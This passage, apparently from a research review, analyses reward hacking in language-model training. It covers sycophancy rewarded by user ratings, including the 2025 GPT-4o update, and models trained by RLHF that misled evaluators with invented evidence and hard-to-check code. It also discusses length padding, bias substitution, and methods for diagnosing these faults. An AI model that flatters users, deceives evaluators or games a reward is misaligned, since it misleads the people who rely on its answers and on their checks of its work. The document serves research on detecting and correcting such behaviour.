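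These measurements show utilization, which is how much a reward model relies on agreement. The validity of agreement does not need to be measured here because every response that agrees is wrong. It is not yet known whether a reward model's reliance on agreement predicts what optimization will do.

For best-of-N sampling, Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for the change in the rate of agreement:

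change = N · Cov_ref(A, U^(N−1))

A is 1 if a response agrees and 0 if it corrects, and U is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than that response. With N = 16, a response at the median has a weight of 0.0005, and one at the 99th percentile has 13.8. The highest-scoring responses therefore dominate the result, as they do under strong exponential reweighting.

In the experiment, the reward model's average scores were enough to predict whether best-of-N would increase or reduce sycophancy. As N grew, the share of sycophantic responses rose on prompts where the reward model had favored agreement and fell on the rest, which were the majority. An average over all prompts would have hidden this difference. The prediction held even though the responses used to sort the prompts came from a different model than the one best-of-N sampled from. After reinforcement learning,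 the model was more sycophantic overall than before.

Shapira and colleagues also derive when preference labels produce a reward that favors agreement. For each pair of an agreeing and a correcting response, they calculate the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing one, then average over pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences exactly, the learned reward favors agreement on average when this number is positive. It can be negative even when annotators usually prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if annotators compare one correction with four agreeing responses, and prefer agreement 60 percent of the time in three of the comparisons but only 5 percent of the time in the fourth, the average log-odds is −0.43 and the reward favors the correction on average.

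They conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because someone who holds a false belief tends to prefer the answer that shares it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect this kind of rating.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 to limit the effects and began restoring the previous version the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributes the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

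OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It considered the ratings generally useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but noted that they can favor more agreeable responses. This account fits the covariance identity. If one signal penalizes agreement and another rewards it, their relative weights determine whether training makes agreement more or less common.

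The checks before release mostly missed the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. The small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. But OpenAI's metrics for those tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the model had just trained on, so the tests were not an independent measure of quality. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

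This is the clearest case of user approval becoming a weaker guide to quality in a deployed product, but OpenAI inferred the weakening from the model's behavior. Neither account gives figures for how well approval tracked quality before or after the update, how heavily training weighted the ratings, or how much each change contributed.

### People as judges

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people whether short self-descriptions, such as dating and job profiles, were written by a person or an AI. In the three main experiments, participants were right only 50 to 52 percent of the time, but they agreed with one another slightly more than chance would produce. Separate regressions estimated which cues participants relied on and which cues actually indicated AI authorship.

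| Cue | Odds that people judged the text to be AI | Odds that it was AI | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +10.5% | +23% | Same direction |
| Repetition | +8% | +47% | Same direction |
| Grammatical errors | +5% | −15% | Reversed |
| Long words, rare word pairs | Higher | Lower | Reversed |
| First-person speech, family topics | Lower | No clear difference | Used without being valid |

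A rule based only on nonsense and repetition would have been right 58.8 percent of the time. In Laubrock's 2026 study, language models judging chat messages made the same mistake of using the long-word cue in the wrong direction.

Jakesch and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict which texts people would take for human, and used them to select AI-written profiles. This resembles best-of-n sampling against a model of the human judge. New participants took the selected profiles for human 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 51.6 percent for unselected AI profiles and 51.7 percent for profiles written by people. On an equal mix of AI and human-written profiles, these rates imply that selection lowered accuracy from about chance to 43 percent, which is worse than chance. The study measured the validity of individual cues only before selection, and it tested judgments of authorship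 rather than quality.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested correctness instead, using models of about 7 billion parameters trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The models either answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for their answer, or wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They judged responses to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each response came from the model before or after training.

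| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Approval of wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Evaluators can err by approving a wrong response or rejecting a right one, so the changes in approval and error together show which responses received the extra approvals. If correctness had stayed exactly constant, approvals of wrong responses would have risen by 8, 11 and 14 percentage points of all responses, in the order of the table, while approvals of right ones would have changed by +1, −5 and 0. Nearly all of the extra approvals therefore went to wrong responses.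 The loss of achievement here is measured rather than inferred, because the same kind of evaluator judged both sets of responses and the judgments were checked against an answer key.

It is less certain which cues misled the evaluators. Wen and colleagues concluded from the evaluators' comments that the trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. The programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for. The researchers had also designed the programming reward to imitate evaluators, who mostly ran a few simple tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness and 0.63 between the evaluators themselves. A policy that learned to pass simple tests without solving the problem was therefore likely to convince the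 evaluators too. With more time or better tools, they might have caught more of the errors.

### Training that did no harm

Optimizing an imperfect score sometimes leaves quality unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an experiment by Wahi in which a revised prompt raised a score for agreement between a model's rationales and a reference from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The increase came from imitating vocabulary, and the model's precision in identifying defects did not improve.

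Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. The reward was highest at a target of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the dataset, and decreased for shorter or longer responses. They also tried choosing the longest of eight responses from the starting model. The table shows how often the AlpacaFarm panel preferred each method's answers to the starting model's, with the average length in tokens in parentheses.

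| Dataset | Learned reward | Length only | Length only, no KL penalty | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 53% (167) | 48% (141) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 58% (248) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 51% (163) | 52% (117) |

With the KL penalty, rewarding length alone did about as well as the learned reward model on all three datasets, so optimizing a single surface cue improved the answers by the panel's standard. Without the penalty, the improvement largely disappeared on WebGPT and RLCD, even though the answers got longer. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive text, which the starting model would rarely write, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive. The panel's possible bias toward length cannot explain the difference on those two datasets, because the longer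 answers did worse.

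## Correcting a reward model's reliance on a cue

Retraining on counterfactual pairs, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, lowers a reward model's preference for a cue, but someone still has to decide how far to lower it. If the writer of the responses can produce the cue at will, the target should be below the weight that best predicts quality, because a larger weight increases the reward for faking the cue.

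### The best weight on a cue that agents can fake

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a designer who scores agents on data that the agents can manipulate. A search engine, for example, wants to rank websites by relevance, but it sees only text and metadata, which site owners can adjust to rank higher. Each agent has a true quality η, which the designer wants to know, and a gaming ability γ. The designer commits to a score y = w·x + constant, where x is the cue and w its weight. The agent then responds with:

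x = η + m·w·γ

Here m measures how easy the cue is to manipulate. The more weight the designer puts on the cue, the more agents inflate it, and those with high gaming ability inflate it most. The designer wants to minimize the average of (y − η)².

Suppose m is 1, and quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, each with variance 1. The cue then has variance 1 + w² and covariance 1 with quality. Its validity is 1/sqrt(1 + w²), and a regression of quality on the cue gives the cue a weight of 1/(1 + w²). With the best constant term, the average squared error is (1 − w)² + w⁴.

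| Weight the designer uses | Validity of the cue | Weight that fits the resulting data | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A naive designer collects data while nothing depends on the cue, estimates a weight of 1 and uses it. Agents then inflate the cue, and the error becomes as large as if the designer had ignored it. If the designer instead uses 0.68, refitting on the resulting data gives 0.68 again, which Frankel and Kartik call a fixed point. The best weight is 0.59. Refitting on data collected at that weight would give 0.74, so the designer has to keep the weight below the one that best fits the current data.

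At the fixed point, the weight minimizes the error on the data it produces, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit. Lowering it also reduces the inflation, and this benefit is proportional to the change. Frankel and Kartik prove that, for linear scoring rules, the best weight is positive and lies below every positive fixed point.

The same effect appears in matching when there is a second cue that agents can't inflate, equal to quality plus independent noise of variance 1. The weights that fit their own data are 0.59 on the gameable cue and 0.21 on the other, and they give a matching of exactly 1 and an achievement of 0.892. The weights with the smallest error, 0.50 and 0.25, lower matching to 0.99 but raise achievement to 0.905, because agents inflate the gameable cue less. Perfect matching is therefore the wrong aim when the judge's weights affect the cues. Frankel and Kartik similarly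 suggest that a credit score should rely less on how much of their credit borrowers use and more on the length of their credit history, if the history is harder to manipulate.

### Gaming and real improvement

In this model, inflating the cue never changes quality. Computer scientists who study strategic classification (decisions about people who adapt to the decision rule) also consider effort that is valuable in itself. For example, a student can raise a test score by memorizing tricks or by learning the subject.

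Frankel and Kartik note that their result can reverse if the designer values the effort, because a higher weight encourages more of it. It can also reverse if gaming ability is part of what the designer wants to know. For example, students who are good at preparing for tests may also do well in later courses. In the example with m = 1, the best weight rises above the fixed point once gaming ability makes up more than 38 percent of the target.

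A policy can lengthen an answer by repeating itself or by adding a missing step, and a reward for length is the same for both. The right weight on length therefore depends on which the policy does. When Singhal and colleagues trained policies to maximize length alone, how the policies lengthened their answers seemed to depend partly on the KL penalty.

### How a policy differs from these agents

Frankel and Kartik's designer needs scores that are close to the true quality, so the overall size of the weights matters. In a reward model, the overall size matters only relative to the KL coefficient β, because multiplying every score by a constant c has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by c. Halving every weight therefore has the same effect as doubling β. Only the relative weights can be chosen independently of β, so the two-cue example is the closer analogy.

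In Frankel and Kartik's model, the cue loses information because agents differ in how much they inflate it. If every website inflated its data by the same amount, the search engine could subtract that amount. A policy is a single agent, so the differences have to be among its responses. For instance, an open question leaves more room for padding than a request for a date, and some samples contain more padding than others. Frankel and Kartik also consider a case where agents don't differ in gaming ability and scores pile up at a maximum. The scores in Liu and colleagues' study show a similar pattern for the policies that reached the top score on almost every response.

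The agents know the scoring rule and weigh a better score against the effort or money needed to inflate the cue. A policy learns only from the scores of the responses it generates, and the KL term is its only explicit penalty. A search engine is meant to score existing websites accurately, whereas a developer wants better responses and benefits from accurate scores only if training against them improves the responses.

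### Changing the training data

A developer can balance the preference data so that longer responses win no more often than shorter ones, but this can overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* found that some leading reward models had come to favor shorter answers, which made them less likely to prefer a verbose correct math solution to a concise wrong one. *Reward Bias Substitution* attributes this bias to how the models' developers curated the data for length.

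Another option is to add ties, which are pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in a cue. Each response is labeled the winner half the time, so training on the pair rewards neither. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) ask in *Selective Tie Learning* which ties are worth adding. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats β · log(π/π_ref) as a response's score.

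Let m now be the difference in score between the two tied responses, and d the difference in their spurious features, which are features that do not affect the true preference. Averaged over both labelings, the loss and its gradient with respect to the weights on those features are:

loss = −½ · [log sigmoid(m) + log sigmoid(−m)]

gradient = (β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d

The gradient from a tied pair is zero when the policy already scores the two responses equally, and it grows with the difference in score. The update can still go in an unhelpful direction, because DPO adjusts the other weights at the same time, and it can even increase the policy's reliance on spurious features.

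Identifying exactly which ties are best for training requires knowing which features are spurious and how the training loss curves. Moya and colleagues show that, if the feature differences follow a particular normal distribution, the expected benefit of a small amount of training on a tie with score difference m is proportional to m · tanh(m/2). A tie with a score difference of 2 therefore has about 76 times the expected benefit of one with a difference of 0.2, so a developer can select the ties with the largest differences. In experiments on simple models, neural networks and language models, ties selected this way reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ties.

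Ties push the weight on a cue toward zero, so they suit only cues that should have no weight. They also share the problem that Reber and colleagues found with rewritten responses. Moya and colleagues create a tie by altering the cue in a preferred response. If the change also makes the response worse, training teaches the policy that the two versions are equally good.

### Changing the reward

The simplest way to correct the reward itself is to subtract a penalty, such as a fixed number of points per token. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Park and colleagues that added a length penalty to DPO. The outputs got shorter, but in 11 of 12 settings with a penalty, length still explained 19 to 37 percent of the variance in the policy's implicit score on its own responses. The penalty was in the training objective, so it limited the length of the policy's outputs without removing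 the implicit score's dependence on length.

A developer can also give a reward model separate output heads, so that one head absorbs the effect of length and can be discarded. This was one of the two methods that lowered agreement with annotators in the experiments by Bu and colleagues.

A third approach subtracts the part of a trained reward model's score that length predicts, without changing the model. *Reward Bias Substitution* re-tested two published methods of this general kind on five reward models. One fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts the curve. The other finds a direction in the model's internal state that separates long from short responses to the same prompt, and removes it. In the tests, a small language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model picked the best one.

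Subtracting the curve did not weaken the correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt, which are the only responses best-of-n compares. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average size of this correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it rose from 0.076 to 0.096. When responses to different AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

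Suppose, for example, that the answers to one question have 100 and 200 words and score 1 and 2, while the answers to another have 300 and 400 words and score 5 and 6. Within each question, the longer answer scores 1 point higher. A least-squares line fitted to all four answers has a slope of 1.8 points per 100 words, because the second question has both longer answers and higher scores. After subtracting that line, the adjusted scores have zero correlation with length across the four answers, but within each question the longer answer now scores 0.8 points lower than the shorter one.

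Three of the five reward models reversed in this way on AlpacaEval.

| Reward model | Original | Curve subtracted | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | +0.04 |

The table shows the correlation between score and length within prompts. Removing a direction did better on this measure than subtracting the curve, probably because it learns the direction from responses to the same prompt. It also improved the selected AlpacaEval answers for four of the five reward models, judged by a win rate that controls for length. Subtracting the curve improved the answers for two models and made them worse for two, though all four win rates were within 2 points of even. With the Allen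 AI model, subtracting the curve also lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

### Collecting new labels during training

Developers can also label the policy's current responses and refit the reward model as training proceeds, so that the labels come from the population the reward model has to judge. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a reason to do this from RewardBench 2, which found that reward models with high benchmark scores can still give poor results in reinforcement learning when the reward model and the policy have different origins.

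Frankel and Kartik's model suggests a limit to what refitting can achieve. In the one-cue example, a designer who starts with a weight of 1 and refits after every round would use 1, 0.50, 0.80, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually settle at the fixed point of 0.68, which is above the best weight of 0.59. If the cue were three times as easy to manipulate, the weights would end up alternating between 0.87 and 0.13, while the best weight is 0.33. The weights swing because a high weight makes agents inflate the cue, so the next weight is low, and the cue becomes trustworthy again. Refitting on the data from all rounds together should damp these swings, but it would not bring the weight below the fixed point.

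Each round can also create a problem for the next, for example if correcting for length makes the policy overconfident.

### When correcting one cue changes another

*Reward Bias Substitution*, by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, gives this problem a formal definition. It starts with a list of features, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. The linear reliance of a reward model on these features is the set of weights that best predicts its scores from them on an audit distribution:

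g = (average of Φ·Φᵀ)⁻¹ · (average of Φ·r)

Φ is the vector of features and r is the score. This is utilization in the sense of a regression weight. The standard correction subtracts the contribution of one feature:

corrected score = r − g_i · φ_i

Subtracting feature i's term from the reward sets its weight to zero on the audit distribution and leaves the other weights unchanged, but training can still change the feature. Suppose a judge weights evidence and length at 0.5 each, the two cues correlate at 0.5, and responses follow a normal distribution. By the covariance identity, average length then grows at a rate of 0.75. Subtracting the length term reduces this rate to 0.25, not zero, because answers with more evidence still tend to be longer.

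The correction can also slow improvement in quality. Suppose quality depends only on evidence. Quality improves at a rate of 0.75 under the original judge, because selecting for length also selects for evidence, but at a rate of only 0.50 under the corrected judge. Much of this loss comes from the smaller spread of the scores, whose standard deviation falls from 0.87 to 0.50. If the developer rescales the corrected scores to the original spread, quality improves at a rate of 0.87, faster than before the correction. Whether the correction helps therefore depends on whether one compares policies at the same β or at the same distance from the reference policy. Lamparth and colleagues compare them at the same β in their main definitions, and recommend also reporting the spread of the scores or using a rescaled version of the correction.

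Corrections are classified by comparing the optimal policy trained on the original score with the one trained on the corrected score. A feature counts as spurious if, given the prompt and the other listed features, it does not affect average true quality on the audit distribution.

| Effect on true quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
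| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

A separate category covers corrections whose class depends on the audit data. For example, a length correction may succeed when fitted to human labels but fail when fitted to an LLM judge's labels.

"Changes" in the definition includes decreases. If confident answers in the reference policy tend to be long, removing a reward for length makes the policy less confident, and this still counts as substitution when quality does not improve. Confidence rises only if it is associated with shorter answers, which is plausible because hedges and qualifications add words.

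### What an audit can't distinguish

The first of the study's two theorems is that scores computed on an audit distribution cannot always distinguish a successful correction from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the benchmark has access to the true quality of every audited response.

The proof constructs four cases that look identical in the audit and differ only in the reference policy. The features are length, confidence and substance, and they are independent in the audit data. True quality is substance, the reward model adds up all three features, and the correction removes length. The table shows what the correction changes at β = 1.

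| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with substance | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Ceasing to reward length helps in the first row, where longer responses have less substance, and hurts in the last row, where they have more. The audit data contain neither of these correlations between length and substance, and no test on the data can show which policy the developer will train. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise in the two middle rows and the classes would stay the same.

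The theorem assumes optimal policies, and its proof uses normally distributed features, cut off at large values to keep the scores bounded. The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. It also assumes that the audit distribution differs from the distribution of the reference policy's responses. If the two are the same and β is known, an auditor can reweight the audited responses to predict the effect of training, at least under weak optimization pressure.

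In practice, audits give some information about how optimization will turn out. In an experiment the study cites, Xueru Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise, optimized a policy against each, and judged the outcomes using the other reward models as the standard of quality. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with the outcome of 0.75 under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. But reward models with similar accuracy led to substantially different outcomes.

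Tests that only check rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores, which act like changes in β.

By the second theorem, the classes can be told apart if the evaluation also includes responses from the two trained policies, their true quality, and a list of which features are spurious. The proof is short because the classes are defined by average quality and average feature values under those policies, and both can be calculated from this information. The theorem also requires that the averages be finite and that the features not duplicate one another. Its conditions are hard to satisfy, since a developer who could measure the true quality of any response would have little need for a reward model.

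### A length penalty in training

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They used GRPO for 600 steps with β = 0.02, and subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

reward = score − λ · tokens/100

The experiments covered three penalties, each run with four random seeds. Accuracy was measured on TriviaQA, which has factual questions that require a written answer, and on MMLU, which is multiple choice. On TriviaQA, the model also had to state the probability that its answer was correct.

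| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

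Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline. The researchers classify the run with λ = 8 as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as a proxy for true quality and stated confidence as the spurious feature. They attribute this to reward models' preference for confident answers and to the length penalty, which removes the hedging that would have kept confidence down.

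With the penalty, the policy became more overconfident, mostly because it was wrong more often. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 points of that increase and higher stated confidence for 4. The experiment does not show that the rise in confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues also did not measure whether the reward model relied more on confidence in the trained policy's responses, or whether the penalty made the policy decline more questions. Without the 4-point rise in confidence, the same loss of accuracy would count as overcorrection.

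The strength of the penalty also matters. At λ = 4, responses were about as long as before training, and the effects on accuracy and confidence were at or near the edge of statistical significance. The harm was clear at λ = 8, which made responses shorter than the original model's. The size of that harm is uncertain, since the 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment used one small policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a single LLM judge graded the TriviaQA answers.

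The penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy, measured by how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. Another kind of sycophancy may be more sensitive to length. The researchers analyzed 14,375 responses from eight models to people describing personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged them at fault. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favor endorsement, though this is a correlation in existing responses. The models' separate yes-or-no verdicts on the same conflicts were not reliably related to response length.

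### Evidence for published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough to show that a correction was successful as Lamparth and colleagues define it.

- Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the re-test of the length corrections.
- Twelve reported better quality under the trained or selected policy but did not measure a stated list of other spurious features.
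- The remaining 13 did not measure the change in true quality under the policy.

None of the 30 studies measured the trained policy's confidence, but the corrections may still have worked. A method that improves quality may be worth using even if another cue changes, and the twelve studies in the second group have direct evidence of improvement by their own measures. The re-test did not track other features either, so where subtracting the curve made the selected answers worse, the cause could be overcorrection or substitution.

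The researchers recommend testing a correction with at least two reference policies, using best-of-n sampling or a short training run, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with quality. If quality falls, they suggest repeating the test with only a fraction of the correction. If a weaker correction beats the original reward model, the full one was too strong. If no weaker correction does, the full one probably removed something that predicts quality. This is a real possibility given the disagreement over length and informativeness.

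These tests can rule out substitution only among the features on the list. For example, a policy that has switched from length to invented quotations would pass if nobody counted quotations. The definitions also use only averages. If a policy became more confident in its wrong answers and less confident in its right ones, and the two changes cancelled out in the average, the test would show no change.

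## Using the lens model to diagnose reward hacking

When a policy's score rises while the quality of its responses falls, the judge may be giving its cues the wrong weights, the cues may no longer predict quality, or the judge may be responding to something nobody recorded. Each fault needs a different remedy. A developer can try to tell them apart by computing the terms of the lens model equation repeatedly as the policy trains. Researchers have used each part of the procedure below, but the combination is a proposal, not an established practice.

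### The procedure

1. List the cues in advance, such as length, lists, citations, hedges and agreement with the user.
2. Choose a criterion independent of the training judge, such as an answer key, the result of running a program, or ratings by experts who have time to check.
3. Sample several responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the reference policy, and record the cues, quality and score of each.
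4. Subtract each prompt's average from every variable, so that only differences between answers to the same prompt remain. Then fit the two regressions and compute r_a, G, R_e, R_s and C.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at later checkpoints (saved copies of the policy during training), with the same prompts, the same criterion and the judge frozen.

Each checkpoint needs its own sample because data from a fixed audit distribution cannot show that a correction worked. People who rate quality should not know which checkpoint produced a response. Developers should also fit the regressions on some prompts and compute the correlations on others, to avoid overstating R_e and R_s.

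The samples have to be fairly large. A fall in r_a from 0.40 to 0.30 is about three standard errors with eight responses to each of 200 prompts, but only 1.4 with four responses to each of 100 prompts, where it could easily be chance.

If the judge is frozen, any change in the five numbers must come from the responses, the criterion or sampling error. Achievement is useful on its own because the within-prompt r_a has the same sign as the covariance that determines whether more optimization pressure would improve an ideal policy.

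### Pooled and within-prompt agreement

Step 4 removes differences between prompts because they can make a judge look much better than it is. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores correlated with the reference scores supplied with the data at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt captured only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

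Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81 percent in the reference scores. These figures imply that agreement about which answers to the same prompt were better contributed only about 0.06 of the pooled correlation of 0.47. The rest came from agreement about which prompts had better answers overall.

Landesberg found the same gap for five other judges on a sample of 500 prompts.

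| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible improvement captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The choice of candidate responses also affects the measured correlation. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the main test, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at ranking the serious candidates. A lens analysis should therefore use only responses that the policy under study would write.

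Some of the lost improvement came from rounding. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67 percent of the comparisons within prompts were ties. Asking it to compare two answers directly raised the share of improvement captured from 21 to 61 percent on a matched set of pairs. But in a smaller test with four candidates, direct comparisons by GPT-4.1-mini captured only 12 percent, while its separate scores captured 26 percent. In a lens analysis, heavy rounding would tend to lower R_s.

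Landesberg studied selection among existing answers and did not train a policy. The candidates in the main test came from differently prompted models of two sizes. In a pilot with only 24 prompts, where all four candidates came from one model, the pooled correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, and selection captured 2 percent of the possible improvement. The gap between the two correlations was smaller on mathematics problems with objectively correct answers (0.38 pooled, 0.30 within-prompt), where correctness varied mostly between answers to the same problem.

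### The two-cue judge after optimization

The judge from the worked example weights evidence and length at 0.5 each, while their weights in quality are 0.6 and 0.2. Suppose training changes what longer answers contain but does not change the judge. At first the extra text is useful detail, later it makes no difference, and eventually it is padding that makes the answer worse. Throughout the table, both cues have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, R_s stays at 0.71, and C stays at 0.

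| Weight of length in quality | R_e | G | r_a | Better answer chosen in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 63% |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 60% |
| −0.2 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 56% |

Matching falls by half although the judge has not changed. The same decline is only 7 percentage points in pairwise accuracy, the measure developers usually report. R_e ends where it began, so the two cues together predict quality as well as they did at the start. A judge with the same R_s but weights in the new proportions would have an achievement of 0.45, higher than the original judge's at any point.

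In the last row, higher scores still go with better answers, so more pressure would still improve an ideal policy, but at half the original rate. The covariance reaches zero only when length's weight in quality falls to −0.6, where G is also zero. A falling G can therefore serve as an early warning, before average quality starts to fall.

### Patterns and remedies

| Change since the reference policy | Likely fault | Remedy to try | Other possible causes |
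|---|---|---|---|
| G falls | The judge's weights no longer fit the cues' validities | Label responses from this checkpoint and refit the judge, or reduce its reliance on the cue at fault | An unlisted feature now accompanies a listed cue; cues vary by different amounts than before |
| R_e falls | The listed cues no longer predict quality well | Give the judge better evidence, for example by running code or opening cited sources | Responses have become equally good; quality ratings have become noisier; an important cue is missing from the list |
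| C falls | The judge relies on unlisted features that no longer go with quality | Read the responses that score far above their prediction but have lower quality than predicted, and list what they share | The judge or the criterion depends on a listed cue nonlinearly |
| R_s falls | Unlisted features account for more of the variation in scores | As for C | Responses differ less on the listed cues; more scores are tied |
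| None falls, but average quality does | Training has changed something that hardly varies among this checkpoint's responses | Compare responses from both policies to the same prompts at equal scores | Raters have become stricter |

C can fall while G, R_e and R_s stay the same. In the original two-cue example, lowering C alone from 0 to −0.30 reduces achievement from 0.40 to 0.24.

Refitting the judge after G falls can prompt the policy to change its cues again, as in Frankel and Kartik's model, so the best-fitting weights may not be the best ones to train against. Refitting also helps little when R_e is low, because even perfect weights on the listed cues would predict the criterion poorly.

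R_e and achievement (r_a) can fall because training succeeded. Suppose almost every response becomes well supported, so the standard deviation of evidence shrinks to a fifth of its original value, while all weights and residuals stay the same. R_e then drops from 0.63 to 0.29 and r_a from 0.40 to 0.16. Achievement is lower than in the last row of the two-cue table, where longer answers had become worse, even though nothing has gone wrong here. Developers can recognize this case if they also report average quality, the spread of each variable, and the regression weights in their original units.

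Restricted variation can also hide a fault. If length is the cue whose spread shrinks to a fifth of its original value, G rises to 0.99 even though the judge still overweights length, because length varies too little among those responses for the excess weight to matter.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how strongly the spread in answer quality can affect a related statistic, KR-20. KR-20 measures how consistently the items of a yes-or-no checklist rank responses, and it requires no correct labels. On 180 short science answers, KR-20 was 0.522 when computed from Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 when computed from error-free verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7 percent, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu recommends reporting the spread of the correct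 scores and also computing KR-20 on the correct labels.

In the extreme case, the ratings vary too little to analyze. In Weller and Barkett's credit study, Grok 4.1 Fast rated 99.5 percent of applicants as good risks after receiving feedback that it approved too few. Its cue weights could no longer be meaningfully compared with the bank's. A reward model or judge that gives nearly every response the top score presents the same problem.

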